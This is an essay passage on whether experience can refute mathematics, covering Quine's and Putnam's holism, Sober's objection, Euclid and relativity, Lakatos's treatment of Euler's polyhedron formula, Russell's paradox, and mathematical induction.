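Astronomers once had to consider *M* seriously. The point where the Moon comes closest to the Earth moves around the Earth by about 40 degrees a year. In the 1740s Alexis Clairaut, Leonhard Euler and Jean d'Alembert each calculated from Newton's law of gravitation that it should move only about half as fast. In 1747 Clairaut proposed adding a term to the law. Two years later he found that the error was in the calculation, not in Newton's law. He had cut off an approximation too early, and the terms he had neglected as small supplied most of the missing motion.

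So an observation of the Moon had helped to expose a mathematical mistake, the false claim that Newton's law implies a motion of about 20 degrees a year. The observation did not falsify any theorem. It also could not show that the calculation was at fault. Clairaut at first blamed the law, and he found the mistake only by calculating again.

Quine went much further than this case requires. He held that people can keep any statement as true, whatever happens, if they change enough others, and that "no statement is immune to revision", including the laws of logic. Some physicists and philosophers had proposed giving up the law of excluded middle, that every statement is either true or not, to simplify quantum mechanics. Quine saw no difference in principle between this and the change from Newton to Einstein. If he was right, a change in logic could overturn even the finding that no basic statement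 contradicts a theorem.

Hilary Putnam had defended a version of this doctrine, but in *There Is at Least One A Priori Truth* (1978) he argued that it has an exception. He distinguished statements that people would never in fact give up from statements that it would never be rational to give up, and he placed "Not every statement is both true and false" in the second group. We already know which theory we would have to accept if we denied it, namely the one that contains every statement and its negation. Putnam held up a box and imagined predicting that the paper inside would turn out to be both red and not red, in exactly the same sense, which we know in advance cannot happen.

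The exception is small and does not cover Euclid's theorem on primes, but observation could not refute anything without it. If every statement were both true and false, a failed prediction would also be a successful one, and nothing would count against a theory.

### Why mathematics usually survives

On this view any statement can be given up, yet *M* almost always stays. Quine's explanation was that people try to disturb the whole system as little as possible. Suppose we believe there are brick houses on Elm Street, but we walk down it and see none. We can drop that belief and a few related ones and leave everything else as it was. If we dropped 7 + 5 = 12 instead, we would have to redo every bank balance and every table of planetary positions.

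Quine pictured knowledge as a fabric that touches experience only at its edges, with logic and mathematics near the middle. A statement is "near the edge" only in the sense that people are likely to revise it in response to some particular experience. Carlson, in *Logic and the Structure of the Web of Belief*, argues that this picture is still holistic, even though some statements seem closer to the evidence than others, because Quine kept the structure of the system separate from the question of what confirms it.

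The usual rules of probability can also be used to calculate how much confidence each premise should lose. Sober (2004), in *Likelihood, Model Selection, and the Duhem-Quine Problem*, recommends treating the problem as a matter of degree. Suppose a physicist is 60% confident of a new hypothesis and 99.9% confident of the mathematics, and treats the two as independent. The physicist then observes a result that would be impossible if both were right and equally likely in every other case. Confidence in the hypothesis should fall to about 0.15%, but confidence in the mathematics only to about 99.75%.

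This fits Quine's picture well. But a physicist who starts out 100% confident of the mathematics must stay at 100%, whatever the result. The standard axioms of probability assign probability 1 to every logical truth, so anyone who counts arithmetic as logic has ruled out Quine's view before the experiment begins. A physicist who starts at 99.9% can revise that figure, but has to trust arithmetic completely when calculating the new one.

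### Why scientists seem to need numbers

Holism also gave Quine a reason to believe in mathematical objects. He compared physical objects to Homer's gods. People introduced both to make sense of experience, and physical objects have worked much better for this purpose. He thought people introduced numbers and sets for the same purpose, and that belief in them is justified in the same way.

Philosophers now usually state this view as the indispensability argument. It holds that we ought to believe in whatever is indispensable to our best scientific theories, and that mathematical objects are indispensable to them, so we ought to believe in mathematical objects. The second premise has considerable support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indispensability Arguments in the Philosophy of Mathematics* mentions the infinite-dimensional spaces of quantum mechanics, the differential geometry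 of general relativity and the difference equations of biology.

The argument covers only as much mathematics as science needs. Quine accepted some of the theory of infinite sets, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy he saw no reason to go beyond the "constructible" sets, a restricted class built up in stages by explicit definitions. It would be odd if mathematicians could not accept proofs about larger sets until physicists found a use for them, and Penelope Maddy has objected that set theorists do not choose their axioms by their use in physics.

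If we believe in numbers because science needs them, we would lose that reason if science could do without them. In 1980 Hartry Field tried to show how it could by rewriting Newton's theory of gravitation without numbers, using relations between points such as "lies between" and "is congruent to". Field himself held that "There are infinitely many primes" is untrue because there are no numbers. Philosophers still dispute whether quantum mechanics could be rewritten in the same way. If all of science could be, the indispensability argument would fail and the theorem about primes would lose a source of support, but no observation would have contradicted it.

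Field's project also depends on a claim that is awkward for holists. He argued that good mathematics is conservative, meaning that adding it to a theory about physical things yields no conclusions about those things that did not already follow from the theory. Mathematics only shortens the derivation. If he is right, any failed prediction already followed from the physical theory alone, so the failure refutes that theory whatever one thinks of the mathematics.

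In *What Is Mathematical Truth?*, Putnam (1975) called mathematical knowledge "corrigible and not absolute" and took the success of mathematical ideas in practice as the criterion of their truth. Mathematicians used the calculus for well over a century before they had rigorous definitions for it, and Putnam believed that they would have kept it even if nobody had ever found any. He also quoted Ernst Zermelo's defence of the axiom of choice, which says that for any collection of non-empty sets, however large, there is a way of picking one member from each. Zermelo admitted that he could not prove the axiom, but he pointed out that mathematicians had been using it successfully in many fields and listed theorems that seemed impossible to prove without it. The logician Martin Davis (2018) similarly argues in *Pragmatic platonism* that all mathematical knowledge is empirical to a greater or lesser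 extent.

These are good reasons for adopting an axiom, and they resemble a physicist's reasons for adopting a hypothesis. But most of the successes Zermelo cited were theorems, and none was an experimental result.

Putnam did not share Quine's belief in abstract objects. Bueno (2013), in *Putnam and the Indispensability of Mathematics*, finds three philosophies of mathematics in Putnam's work, each meant to make mathematical statements objectively true or false without such objects. In one of them, Euclid's theorem becomes the claim that if there were a structure satisfying the Peano axioms, it would contain infinitely many primes, together with the claim that such a structure is possible. The first claim is close to the derivability claims discussed earlier. It is hard to think of an observation that would contradict either claim.

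### What happened to Euclid's triangle

Holists have one case in which physicists gave up mathematics that nearly everyone had considered certain. Euclid proved that the angles of every triangle add up to 180 degrees. A line through the top corner parallel to the base makes an angle on each side of the triangle's top angle, and these two angles are equal to the angles at the base. Together with the top angle they form a straight line, so the three add up to 180 degrees. The proof relies on the axiom that exactly one parallel to a given line passes through a point outside it.

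A triangle on the Earth's surface can have three right angles, or 270 degrees in all. One such triangle runs from the North Pole to the equator, a quarter of the way around the equator, and back to the Pole. Its sides are arcs of great circles, the shortest routes on the surface. Any two great circles meet, so the parallel line that Euclid's proof starts from does not exist on a sphere.

The excess over 180 degrees is 720 degrees multiplied by the fraction of the sphere that the triangle covers, here one eighth. For a triangular field of one square kilometre, the excess is only about five thousandths of a second of arc (a second of arc is 1/3600 of a degree), so farmers could measure their fields for centuries without noticing any departure from Euclid's geometry.

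The globe does not refute Euclid, because one can describe its great circles as curved lines in ordinary Euclidean space. But space itself might be curved. In the early nineteenth century, the Russian mathematician Nikolai Lobachevsky developed a geometry in which more than one parallel to a line passes through a point outside it, and the angles of a triangle add up to less than 180 degrees. Putnam notes that Lobachevsky always regarded the question of which geometry describes physical space as empirical.

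Light passing the Sun provided a test. If light is treated as a stream of particles falling under Newton's law, a ray that grazes the Sun should bend by about 0.87 seconds of arc. In 1911 Einstein got nearly the same value from an early version of his theory, in which space was still Euclidean. In the final theory, space near the Sun is also curved, which doubles the predicted bending to 1.75 seconds.

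Photographs of the 1919 eclipse from the island of Principe gave about 1.61 seconds, and those from one telescope at Sobral in Brazil gave about 1.98. Another telescope at Sobral gave about 0.9, close to the Newtonian value. The astronomers gave this result little weight because the images were out of focus and they suspected that the Sun's heat had distorted a mirror. They were choosing which premise to give up, as Quine would have expected. Later measurements supported their choice. In 1979 a group remeasured the out-of-focus plates with modern equipment and got about 1.55, and radio astronomers have since confirmed Einstein's value to within a few hundredths of one per cent.

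Also in 1979, astronomers discovered a quasar (the very bright core of a distant galaxy) that appears twice in the sky because a galaxy in front of it bends its light around both sides. If "straight line" means the path of light through empty space, two straight lines leave the quasar and meet again at the Earth. Mill had used "Two straight lines cannot inclose a space" as his chief example of an axiom learned from experience. He was right that experience bears on the axiom when people apply it to light, but the quasar is an exception to it, and he thought it had none.

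Even so, physicists could have kept Euclidean geometry. The French mathematician Henri Poincaré had predicted that they always would, explaining any odd measurements by saying that light bends or that rulers change their length. Physicists instead chose curved space because they judged that it made the theory as a whole simpler.

The telescope observations refuted the applied claim that light rays and rigid bodies behave as Euclid's lines and figures do. They did not affect the derivability claim, because it still follows from Euclid's axioms that a triangle's angles add up to 180 degrees, however light behaves near the Sun. Mathematicians have found faults in Euclidean proofs, but not by measurement. Hempel described one proof that assumes that two lines, each drawn from a corner of a triangle to the middle of the opposite side, cross inside the triangle. They do, but this does not follow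 from Euclid's postulates, so mathematicians added further postulates about the order of points on a line.

A holist will find this too convenient. Putnam pointed out that before relativity most people, including most scientists, could not think of any observation that would justify abandoning Euclid's account of physical space. He called such a truth "contextually" a priori, meaning that it is secure relative to what people know at the time. No single measurement could have overthrown Euclid's account, because scientists first needed a whole rival theory. In his view, they discovered that something they had thought inconceivable, such as a universe that is finite but has no boundary, was conceivable and quite probably real. He denied that they had merely changed the meanings of their words.

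On this view, the separation of pure from applied geometry was a retreat. People had believed that Euclid's theorem was true of real triangles, and when that became doubtful, they said the theorem had only ever been about what follows from the axioms. This may be no better than defending the claim that all swans are white by refusing to call a black bird a swan.

I think it is, because the mathematicians who made the separation were open about leaving the claim about real triangles to physicists, who could find it false. The man with the swans goes on as if he had been right about birds. The separation also came some years before the eclipse photographs. By the turn of the century the German mathematician David Hilbert treated geometry as a network of concepts based on axioms. Rowe (2006) reports that Hilbert recognised its roots in experience but held that the question of why it fits our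 perceptions of space lies outside mathematics. But Putnam is right about the earlier period. A geometer in 1750 who said that the angles of every triangle make 180 degrees was making a claim about space, and that claim was false.

### Sober's objection

Einstein developed relativity using the same arithmetic and calculus as his predecessors. In *Mathematics and Indispensability* (1993), the philosopher Elliott Sober used facts like this to object to holism. He argued that an observation tests a hypothesis only against a rival, and that it favours whichever of the two made it more probable.

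Suppose astronomers measure a deflection of 1.6 seconds of arc, with errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3. Einstein's theory predicts 1.75 and Newton's predicts 0.87. The measurement is about 17 times as probable under Einstein's prediction as under Newton's, so it strongly favours Einstein. But the astronomers use the same arithmetic and the same theory of errors to calculate both probabilities. The ratio therefore compares Einstein's theory plus arithmetic with Newton's theory plus arithmetic, and is not evidence for or against arithmetic itself.

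Sober also objected that if successful predictions confirm the mathematics in a theory, as holists claim, failed ones should count against it, but scientists never treat them that way. Putnam had faced a version of this objection in the discussion after his 1975 paper. The mathematician Hans Freudenthal asked whether good mathematics or good physics deserved the credit for landing a rocket on the Moon, and whether mathematics was to blame if nobody could predict the next Vice-President. Putnam credited both subjects with the landing but considered predicting the Vice-President a problem for political science.

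Holists can explain this by the policy of least disturbance, since correcting a theory of elections disturbs far fewer other beliefs than correcting arithmetic would. The policy accounts for what scientists do, but it does not show that the rocket was evidence for arithmetic.

Mark Colyvan, the leading recent defender of the indispensability argument, has replied that scientists judge theories not only by how probable they make the data but also by how simple they are and how much they unify. A theory with richer mathematics may do better on the last two criteria. He is right, and Sober's test leaves those criteria out. But if the case for the mathematics depends on them, it no longer rests on the observations alone.

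Others deny that rivals always share their mathematics. The intuitionists, followers of the Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer, accept only objects and proofs that one can construct, and so reject parts of ordinary mathematics. Putnam claimed that Newton's law of gravitation is false by their standards. Even if he is right, the law's success would count against them in Sober's kind of test only if they predicted something different about the planets. If they just cannot derive the usual prediction, there is nothing to compare it with. Euclid and Einstein did provide two different predictions, but modern mathematicians accept both flat and curved geometries and prove theorems about each, so the eclipse only helped physicists decide which to use.

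### What would settle it

To decide the dispute in the holists' favour, we would need two systems of arithmetic that disagree about a theorem, such as whether 7 × 8 is 56. Physicists would have to combine each system with the same physical assumptions and derive different predictions. The unfamiliar system would have to explain the results better than familiar arithmetic could, even with changes to the physics. People would then have to conclude that 56 had always been the wrong answer. If they concluded only that some objects do not multiply as numbers do, they would be treating the result as they treated the addition of velocities, and Ayer and Hempel could agree with them.

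Such a case is hard to describe in detail, partly because the physicists would need some arithmetic to work out the two predictions. The nearest real proposal is quantum logic, which Putnam defended for many years. By the distributive law of ordinary logic, if a coin is gold and is in either the left drawer or the right one, then either it is gold and in the left drawer or it is gold and in the right one. This law fails in quantum logic. An electron in a box can have a certain momentum and be in either the left half or the right half, although neither "it has that momentum and is in the left half" nor "it has that momentum and is in the right half" is true.

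Putnam saw that a change like this would also affect mathematics. Mathematicians use the distributive law in their proofs, so set theory would have to change too, and physical discoveries might help answer some questions about infinite sets. That would be a real case of experience changing pure mathematics. But physicists have not needed to change their logic. They prove the theorems of quantum mechanics with ordinary logic, including the distributive law, and the predictions they derive this way are among the most accurate in science.

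## Lakatos's view that mathematics has falsifiers of its own

Mill, Quine and their critics argued about whether physical evidence could count against a theorem. Imre Lakatos (1922–1974) agreed with Popper that it could not, but he thought that mathematicians refute one another's results using other mathematics.

Lakatos took a degree in mathematics, physics and philosophy in Hungary. After more than three years in prison, he worked at a mathematics institute in Budapest, where he translated George Pólya's *How to Solve It*, a book about how people find proofs. He left Hungary in 1956, when Soviet troops crushed the uprising, and by 1960 he was teaching in Popper's department at the London School of Economics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016), he believed that the development of mathematics is much closer to Popper's account of science than Popper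 supposed.

Lakatos (1963) presented his main example in *Proofs and Refutations (I)* as a conversation between a teacher and pupils, with the real history in the footnotes. The example concerns informal mathematics, meaning mathematics that has not yet been put into a formal system. The pupils make a guess, test it, prove it, and then find that it is false.

### A formula and its proof

The guess is about polyhedra, which are solids with flat faces. In 1750 Leonhard Euler noticed that the number of corners (*V*) minus the number of edges (*E*) plus the number of faces (*F*) is always 2. For a cube it is 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, and for a pyramid on a square base it is 5 − 8 + 5 = 2. Euler checked many other cases and at first thought they left no room for doubt.

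In 1811 the French mathematician Augustin-Louis Cauchy gave a proof in three steps:

1. Imagine that the polyhedron is hollow and made of thin rubber. Cut out one face and stretch the rest flat on a blackboard. Only a face has gone, so we now need to show that *V* − *E* + *F* is 1. For the cube it is 8 − 12 + 5 = 1.
2. Draw diagonals until every region is a triangle. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, so the total does not change. The cube needs five diagonals, which gives 8 − 17 + 10 = 1.
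3. Take the triangles away one by one. Each time, either one face and one edge disappear, or one face, two edges and one corner. The total stays the same in both cases. The last triangle has 3 − 3 + 1 = 1, so the total must have been 1 all along.

Many nineteenth-century mathematicians thought this settled the matter. In the dialogue, however, a pupil removes a triangle from the middle of the cube's network. One face disappears but no edge or corner does, so the third step is false as stated, although the formula still holds for the cube. Lakatos called a case that refutes a step of the proof a local counterexample, and one that refutes the conjecture itself a global counterexample.

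The teacher proposes removing triangles only from the outer boundary. This fails too, because removing them in a bad order can split the network in two. The step works only if a good order always exists, and no proof of that appeared until 1941.

### The hollow cube and the picture frame

A cube with a cubical hollow inside it has the corners, edges and faces of two cubes, so the total is 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. This is a global counterexample, and it also breaks the first step of the proof. If we cut a face out of the outer cube, the inner one is still closed, and we cannot flatten it without tearing it.

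A square picture frame with mitred corners gives 16 − 32 + 16 = 0 and breaks the same step. A rubber cube would inflate into a ball, but a rubber frame would inflate into a ring, which will not lie flat with one face missing.

The Swiss mathematician Simon Lhuilier published both examples in 1812–13. He had thought of the hollow cube while looking at a friend's mineral collection, in which some transparent crystals had other crystals inside them. The crystals gave him the idea, but he refuted Euler's formula by counting the parts of a solid that he could just as well have imagined. If the inner crystal had turned out to be a reflection, a cube with a cubical hollow would still give 4, whereas the black swan in the Vienna park refutes nothing if Popper made it up.

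The historian of mathematics Teun Koetsier complained in 1991 that Lakatos never managed to say what corresponds in mathematics to Popper's reports of observable events. Shaffer (2015), in *Lakatos' Quasi-empiricism in the Philosophy of Mathematics*, replies that Lakatos's dialogue had already given the answer: imagined objects. This seems right for polyhedra, but it limits the comparison with physics, because people can establish by reasoning alone that a hollow cube's vertices minus its edges plus its faces equals 4. Refuting a mathematical conjecture in this way means proving another mathematical statement, and the refutation is as secure as that proof.

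### Three ways to respond

One pupil, Delta, answers that the hollow cube is not a polyhedron. Delta now defines a polyhedron as a surface, which makes the hollow cube two polyhedra, one inside the other. Someone then suggests two triangular pyramids joined along an edge, which form a single surface and give 6 − 11 + 8 = 3. Delta replies that exactly two faces must meet at every edge of a genuine polyhedron. The picture frame meets this condition, so Delta adds another, about how a plane can cut the solid.

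Lakatos called this method monster-barring. The same method saves "All swans are white" by not counting black swans. Mathematicians had seriously proposed the definitions he discussed. Ernest de Jonquières was still defending Euler's formula in this way in 1890. Another mathematician had suggested withholding the name "polyhedron" from any solid that does not fit the formula, which would make the formula true by definition.

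Another pupil, Beta, accepts the counterexamples and restricts the claim, first to polyhedra without cavities or tunnels. But nobody can tell whether such a list of exceptions is complete. Lhuilier had also listed exceptions, and no others seemed possible to the editor of the journal that published them. Twenty years later Johann Hessel found another exception, the joined pyramids.

Beta then restricts the formula to convex solids, which have no dents or holes. The formula holds for all of these, but the restriction excludes too much. An L-shaped block has a dent, but its 12 vertices, 18 edges and 8 faces still give 12 − 18 + 8 = 2.

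The teacher finds the step of the proof that the counterexample breaks and makes that step a condition of the theorem. A polyhedron is "simple" if we can cut out one face and stretch the rest flat. The improved theorem is that *V* − *E* + *F* = 2 for every simple polyhedron. It covers the L-shaped block and leaves out the hollow cube and the frame, and we can see why from the proof.

The improved theorem is also false. One counterexample is the solid formed by placing a small cube in the middle of the top of a larger one. It is simple, but it has 16 corners, 24 edges and 11 faces, so corners minus edges plus faces equals 3. The exposed part of the larger cube's top is a face shaped like a square ring. If we draw a line across the ring from an inner corner to an outer one, the ring is still in one piece, so we have added an edge but no face. This breaks the second step of Cauchy's proof. The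 teacher therefore adds a second condition, that every diagonal must divide its face into two.

Next, a pupil brings a cylinder. It has three faces (top, bottom and side), two circular edges and no corners, so the total is 0 − 2 + 3 = 1. The cylinder is simple, and it also meets the second condition, because its faces have no corners and therefore no diagonals that could fail to divide them. Alpha, who found most of the earlier counterexamples, protests that no serious mathematician would call a cylinder a polyhedron, and the others point out that Delta used to make the same kind of objection.

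Most readers will side with Alpha about the cylinder, but the example reveals an unstated assumption that every edge ends in corners. Lakatos drew from it the general rule that if a case contradicts the conjecture but none of the listed steps, the list is incomplete, and someone should find the missing step and state it.

The improved theorem has the form "If a polyhedron meets these conditions, then *V* − *E* + *F* = 2." Currie (1979) points out in *Lakatos's Philosophy of Mathematics* that the picture frame does not contradict a statement of this form, because it does not meet the conditions. But the theorem then gives no information about frames. Currie asks whether we want to know only where the original formula holds, or how corners, edges and faces are related in any polyhedron.

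The second question is more interesting, and it has an answer for all the solids above except the joined pyramids and the cylinder. The rule is to count 2 for each separate surface, subtract 2 for each tunnel, and add 1 for each hole in a face. The hollow cube has two surfaces, so it should give 4. The frame should give 2 − 2 = 0, and the cube with a smaller cube on top should give 2 + 1 = 3. The rule also explains why a cube with a square tunnel drilled through it, an example mentioned in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, fits Euler's formula. The tunnel subtracts 2, but the holes it leaves in two faces add 2 back, and 16 − 24 + 10 is 2. While Delta was banning hollow cubes and frames, there was no reason to look for such a rule.

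### Which end of a theory people trust

Lakatos's other main work on this subject, *A Renaissance of Empiricism in the Recent Philosophy of Mathematics*, is about axioms and appeared in 1976, two years after his death. He distinguished two kinds of deductive theory. In a Euclidean theory, people begin with axioms they regard as certain, and truth flows down through valid proofs to the theorems. In a quasi-empirical theory, they begin with consequences they can judge without relying on the axioms. If one of these consequences is false, falsity flows up, and at least one axiom must also be false. Even if all of them are true, the axioms may still be false, so the axioms are never more than well-tested guesses.

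This distinction can be confusing, because valid proofs preserve truth and *modus tollens* works in every theory. Shi (2022), in *The Quasi-Empirical Epistemology of Mathematics*, explains that the distinction is about knowledge. It depends on which statements people have independent reason to accept and would therefore use to correct the others.

Lakatos held that mathematics is quasi-empirical but not empirical. Physics is both, because the consequences that test it are reports of events at particular places and times. Shaffer quotes Lakatos as saying that "nobody will claim" that the potential falsifiers of mathematics are reports of that kind, although Mill had claimed something very similar. Lakatos named two kinds of mathematical falsifier. A logical falsifier is a contradiction that follows from the axioms. A heuristic falsifier is a result of informal mathematics that conflicts with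 a theorem of the formal system meant to capture it.

### A contradiction as a falsifier

The best-known logical falsifier is Russell's paradox. In the late nineteenth century it seemed obvious that every condition determines a set, whose members are exactly the things that meet it. For example, the condition "is a prime number" determines the set of primes. This set is not a member of itself, because it is not a prime number. But the set of all sets with more than three members would be a member of itself, because there are more than three such sets.

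Now take the condition "is not a member of itself", and call the set that it determines *R*.

1. For any *x*, *x* is a member of *R* if and only if *x* is not a member of *x*.
2. Putting *R* for *x*, *R* is a member of *R* if and only if *R* is not a member of *R*.
3. If *R* were a member of itself, then by line 2 it would not be. So *R* is not a member of itself.
4. But then, by line 2 again, *R* is a member of itself.

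Bertrand Russell found this contradiction in 1901. He wrote to Frege about it the following year, while the second volume of Frege's derivation of arithmetic from logic was in press. Frege's axioms allowed one to form *R*, so they were inconsistent.

Most set theorists now use a weaker axiom, which lets us form the set of those members of an existing set *A* that meet a given condition. If we repeat Russell's argument with the set of members of *A* that are not members of themselves, it shows only that this set is not a member of *A*.

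Russell needed no experiment to refute a principle that good mathematicians had thought obvious. He derived a consequence from it, as Popper recommended, and the consequence was a contradiction. The derivability claim was unaffected, because the contradiction does follow from Frege's axioms. Nobody gave up the ordinary sums that Frege had derived from the same axioms.

### Why Russell believed his axioms

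If Frege's axioms were false, they cannot have justified people's belief that 1 + 1 = 2. Russell accepted this and changed his mind about what axioms are for. He and Alfred North Whitehead tried to repair Frege's project in *Principia Mathematica*, where they needed several axioms much less obvious than simple arithmetic, including the axiom of infinity. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, Russell wrote that some premises of mathematics "are believed chiefly because of their consequences". He called this the regressive method and compared it with physics, where people believe Maxwell's equations of electromagnetism because of what follows from them. Russell expected that if the axioms of logic conflicted with ordinary sums, people would change the axioms.

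A conflict of this kind is what Lakatos meant by a heuristic falsifier. Suppose that someone copies out the two axioms for addition and puts one S too many in the second:

- (A) *x* + 0 = *x*
- (B′) *x* + S(*y*) = S(S(*x* + *y*))

We can now prove that 1 + 1 = 3. By B′, S(0) + S(0) is S(S(S(0) + 0)), and by A this is S(S(S(0))), or 3. The two axioms are consistent, since both are true if "*x* + *y*" means "*x* plus twice *y*". The system therefore has no logical falsifier, yet any child who can add knows that something is wrong.

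The child refutes only the claim that these axioms describe addition. The axioms still imply "1 + 1 = 3", which is true under the odd reading. A heuristic falsifier always counts against a formal system as an account of something that people already understood. Lakatos accepted that some theories have no such falsifiers. His example was group theory, an abstract theory of operations such as rotations, where the formal version replaced the informal one so quickly that no independent standard was left.

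Although Lakatos welcomed Russell's comparison with physics, he rejected the idea that true consequences support an axiom. Frege's axioms illustrate why he was suspicious, since they implied every correct sum but were inconsistent. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that Lakatos later urged Popper to accept that scientific theories which pass severe tests are more likely to be near the truth. If successful predictions can support a theory in physics, it is hard to see why true consequences should never support an axiom. Frege's axioms would then be one of the cases in which good evidence misleads.

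### Do contradictions and informal results have the authority to refute?

Shi argues that neither kind of falsifier does what Lakatos wanted. Some logicians have kept the principle that every condition determines a set, and they accept the contradiction about *R*. In ordinary logic, that contradiction would let them prove any statement. For example, from "*R* is a member of itself" it follows that either *R* is a member of itself or 2 + 2 = 5. But *R* is not a member of itself, so 2 + 2 = 5. These logicians therefore use a "paraconsistent" logic, in which a contradiction does not imply everything, and they have recovered a good deal of ordinary set theory in it.

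There are also inconsistent arithmetics. One resembles a clock with four hours. Both "2 + 2 = 0" and "2 + 2 is not 0" hold in it, but "2 + 2 = 1" does not. It has only finitely many numbers, so a machine can decide every statement in its language. Shi concludes that a contradiction does not falsify a theory, and that most mathematicians choose not to work on inconsistent ones.

Shi considers whether Lakatos could reply that these theories are false but useful, like Newton's theory of gravitation, and rejects this reply because people study the theories for merits that no consistent theory has. A better reply is that Russell's argument only shows that anyone who keeps both the principle about sets and ordinary logic must accept that 2 + 2 = 5. Nobody keeps both, since the paraconsistent logicians gave up part of the logic and others gave up the principle. Duhem and Quine described this kind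 of choice in physics. A contradiction can therefore refute a whole theory, including its logic, without showing which part is wrong.

Heuristic falsifiers are more vulnerable to Shi's criticism. An informal result can overrule an axiom only if we have some reason to trust it, and Shi thinks that neither intuition nor experience provides one. Experience does not because mathematicians do not test theories against it. Euclid's geometry, for instance, is still a respectable part of mathematics after Einstein. And mathematicians have often corrected their intuitions to fit a theory. In the nineteenth century Karl Weierstrass and others found that their definitions allowed unbroken curves so jagged that they have no direction at any point. Charles Hermite wrote of turning away in horror from this "lamentable plague", but his colleagues kept the definitions, and students now routinely learn about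 such curves.

Lakatos conceded that a heuristic falsifier is a falsifier "only in a Pickwickian sense", meaning not in the usual sense of the word. It suggests a falsification, and people can ignore the suggestion.

This concedes too much in some cases. Suppose a formal system for arithmetic contained a proof that 17 is not prime. Anyone can divide 17 by each number from 2 to 16 and find a remainder each time, and nobody would revise that result to save the system. The result does not depend on a hazy intuition, and it is not an observation about physical things. Shi's argument leaves aside statements that are true because of what they mean, but simple calculations are the most plausible examples of such statements and also the most plausible falsifiers.

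Currie notes that, according to some people, there have been no "set-theoretic facts" to appeal to since the paradoxes destroyed the informal theory of sets. If they are right, a new axiom about very large sets could conflict only with other axioms or with some calculation about ordinary numbers. Informal results can therefore refute a formal theory, but they carry much more authority in arithmetic than in set theory.

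### Was a restated theorem ever refuted?

In *What is Dialectical Philosophy of Mathematics?*, the philosopher Brendan Larvor reports that people who looked for refutations like those in the dialogue found few overall and almost none in twentieth-century mathematics. Critics have also suspected that no other theorem developed the way Euler's did.

Lakatos's second example was a proof Cauchy published in 1821 that if continuous functions (roughly, those with unbroken graphs) get closer and closer to a limit, the limit is continuous too. The functions *x*, *x*², *x*³ and so on, for *x* from 0 to 1, show how this can fail. Each is continuous, but their limit is not. The powers of any number from 0 up to but not including 1 shrink towards 0 or stay there, while every power of 1 is 1, so the limit is 0 until it jumps to 1 at *x* = 1.

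The Norwegian mathematician Niels Henrik Abel published a counterexample to Cauchy's theorem in 1826 and retreated to a safe class of functions, as Beta retreats to convex solids. In 1847 Philipp Ludwig von Seidel went back to the proof and found the hidden assumption, roughly that the functions approach the limit at a similar rate everywhere. This assumption became a condition of the theorem. The episode fits Lakatos's pattern very well, but Currie points out that Lakatos later thought Cauchy had made no mistake. On this later view, Cauchy had a different theory of the number line, in which the theorem was true.

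Both examples come from the nineteenth century, when key terms such as "polyhedron" and "continuous" were still unsettled. Lakatos had an explanation for this, which he gave through the teacher in his dialogue: proofs improve conjectures mainly in young, growing theories, and in a mature theory the theorem may be the same as the original guess. The scarcity of later refutations is therefore consistent with his view, but it limits what we can learn from his examples about mathematics today.

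In the dialogue, counterexamples refute the restated theorem about simple polyhedra once, and arguably twice. Lakatos admitted that the conversation was "rationally reconstructed" history. In the real history, Lhuilier described the cube with a smaller cube on top in the same paper as the picture frame, so nobody had stated the theorem about simple polyhedra and then been surprised by this counterexample. But the joined pyramids did refute a restated result, because they were not on Lhuilier's list of exceptions.

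Neither result was a theorem in the strict sense, because Cauchy and Lhuilier gave no axioms for polyhedra and had no agreed definition of a polyhedron. Lakatos's teacher openly uses "proof" for any thought experiment that breaks a conjecture into parts, whether or not it guarantees the conclusion, so a false conjecture can have a proof in his sense. In a formal system with valid rules, a proof rules out counterexamples, because anything that satisfies all the axioms must also satisfy the theorem.

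John Worrall and Elie Zahar, who edited *Proofs and Refutations* as a book, made this point against Lakatos in a note. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy agrees with them, with two reservations. A proof that is valid in ordinary logic may not be valid in a paraconsistent one, and a valid proof shows only that the theorem is true if the axioms are. Lakatos relied on the second reservation and on Gödel's results about how hard it is to show that axioms are even consistent.

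Euler's formula now has proofs of the strict kind. In 2008 the logician Jesse Alama published one that a computer had checked, based on a proof by Poincaré that Lakatos had adapted for the dialogue. It covers polyhedra that satisfy a precisely defined condition, which excludes tunnels and cavities. Someone with another strange crystal might still persuade people that the definition leaves out solids they care about. But no solid that meets the condition could give a total other than 2, unless the axioms or the program that checked the proof is faulty.

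## Is mathematical induction a form of empirical induction?

A proof is only as reliable as its axioms, and among the axioms of Peano arithmetic, mathematical induction is the most open to doubt. It says that if zero has a property, and the successor of any number with the property also has it, then every natural number has it. Zoologists also went beyond the cases they had examined when they concluded that all mammals bear live young, and they were wrong because platypuses lay eggs.

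The name "mathematical induction" encourages the comparison with empirical induction. According to *The Relationship Between Scientific Induction and Mathematical Induction* (Fulda, 2013), the logician Augustus De Morgan seems to have introduced the name in an 1838 encyclopedia article. The method is much older, and Francesco Maurolico used it in 1575 to prove that the first *n* odd numbers add up to *n*².

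The psychologists Rips and Asmuth, in *Mathematical Induction and Induction in Mathematics*, recall telling graduate students that people reason deductively and inductively by different methods. A colleague asked whether mathematical induction was a counterexample, since mathematicians use it in deductive proofs all the time. Rips and Asmuth answered that mathematical and empirical induction have little in common except the name, but later decided they had dismissed the question too quickly.

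### One case and a step

Write φ(*n*) for the claim that the number *n* has some property. The rule is:

From φ(0), and "for every *k*, if φ(*k*) then φ(*k* + 1)", infer "for every *n*, φ(*n*)".

The first premise is the base case and the second is the inductive step. A standard example is the proof that 0 + 1 + ... + *n* = *n*(*n* + 1)/2.

1. Base case: for *n* = 0 the sum is 0, and 0 × 1/2 is also 0.
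2. Step: suppose that the formula holds for *k*, so that 0 + 1 + ... + *k* = *k*(*k* + 1)/2. If we add *k* + 1 to both sides, the right-hand side becomes *k*(*k* + 1)/2 + (*k* + 1), which equals (*k* + 1)(*k* + 2)/2. This is what the formula gives for *k* + 1.
3. Conclusion: the formula holds for every *n*.

We checked the formula only for 0. Yet we can now say that the numbers up to 100 add up to 5,050, and we would learn nothing more about the formula by adding them.

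The formula *n*² + *n* + 41 gives a prime for every whole number *n* from 0 to 39, starting with 41, 43 and 47 and ending with 1601. For *n* = 40 it gives 1681, which is 41 × 41. Someone who generalized from the first 40 values, as people do about swans, would have been very confident that the next one would be prime too.

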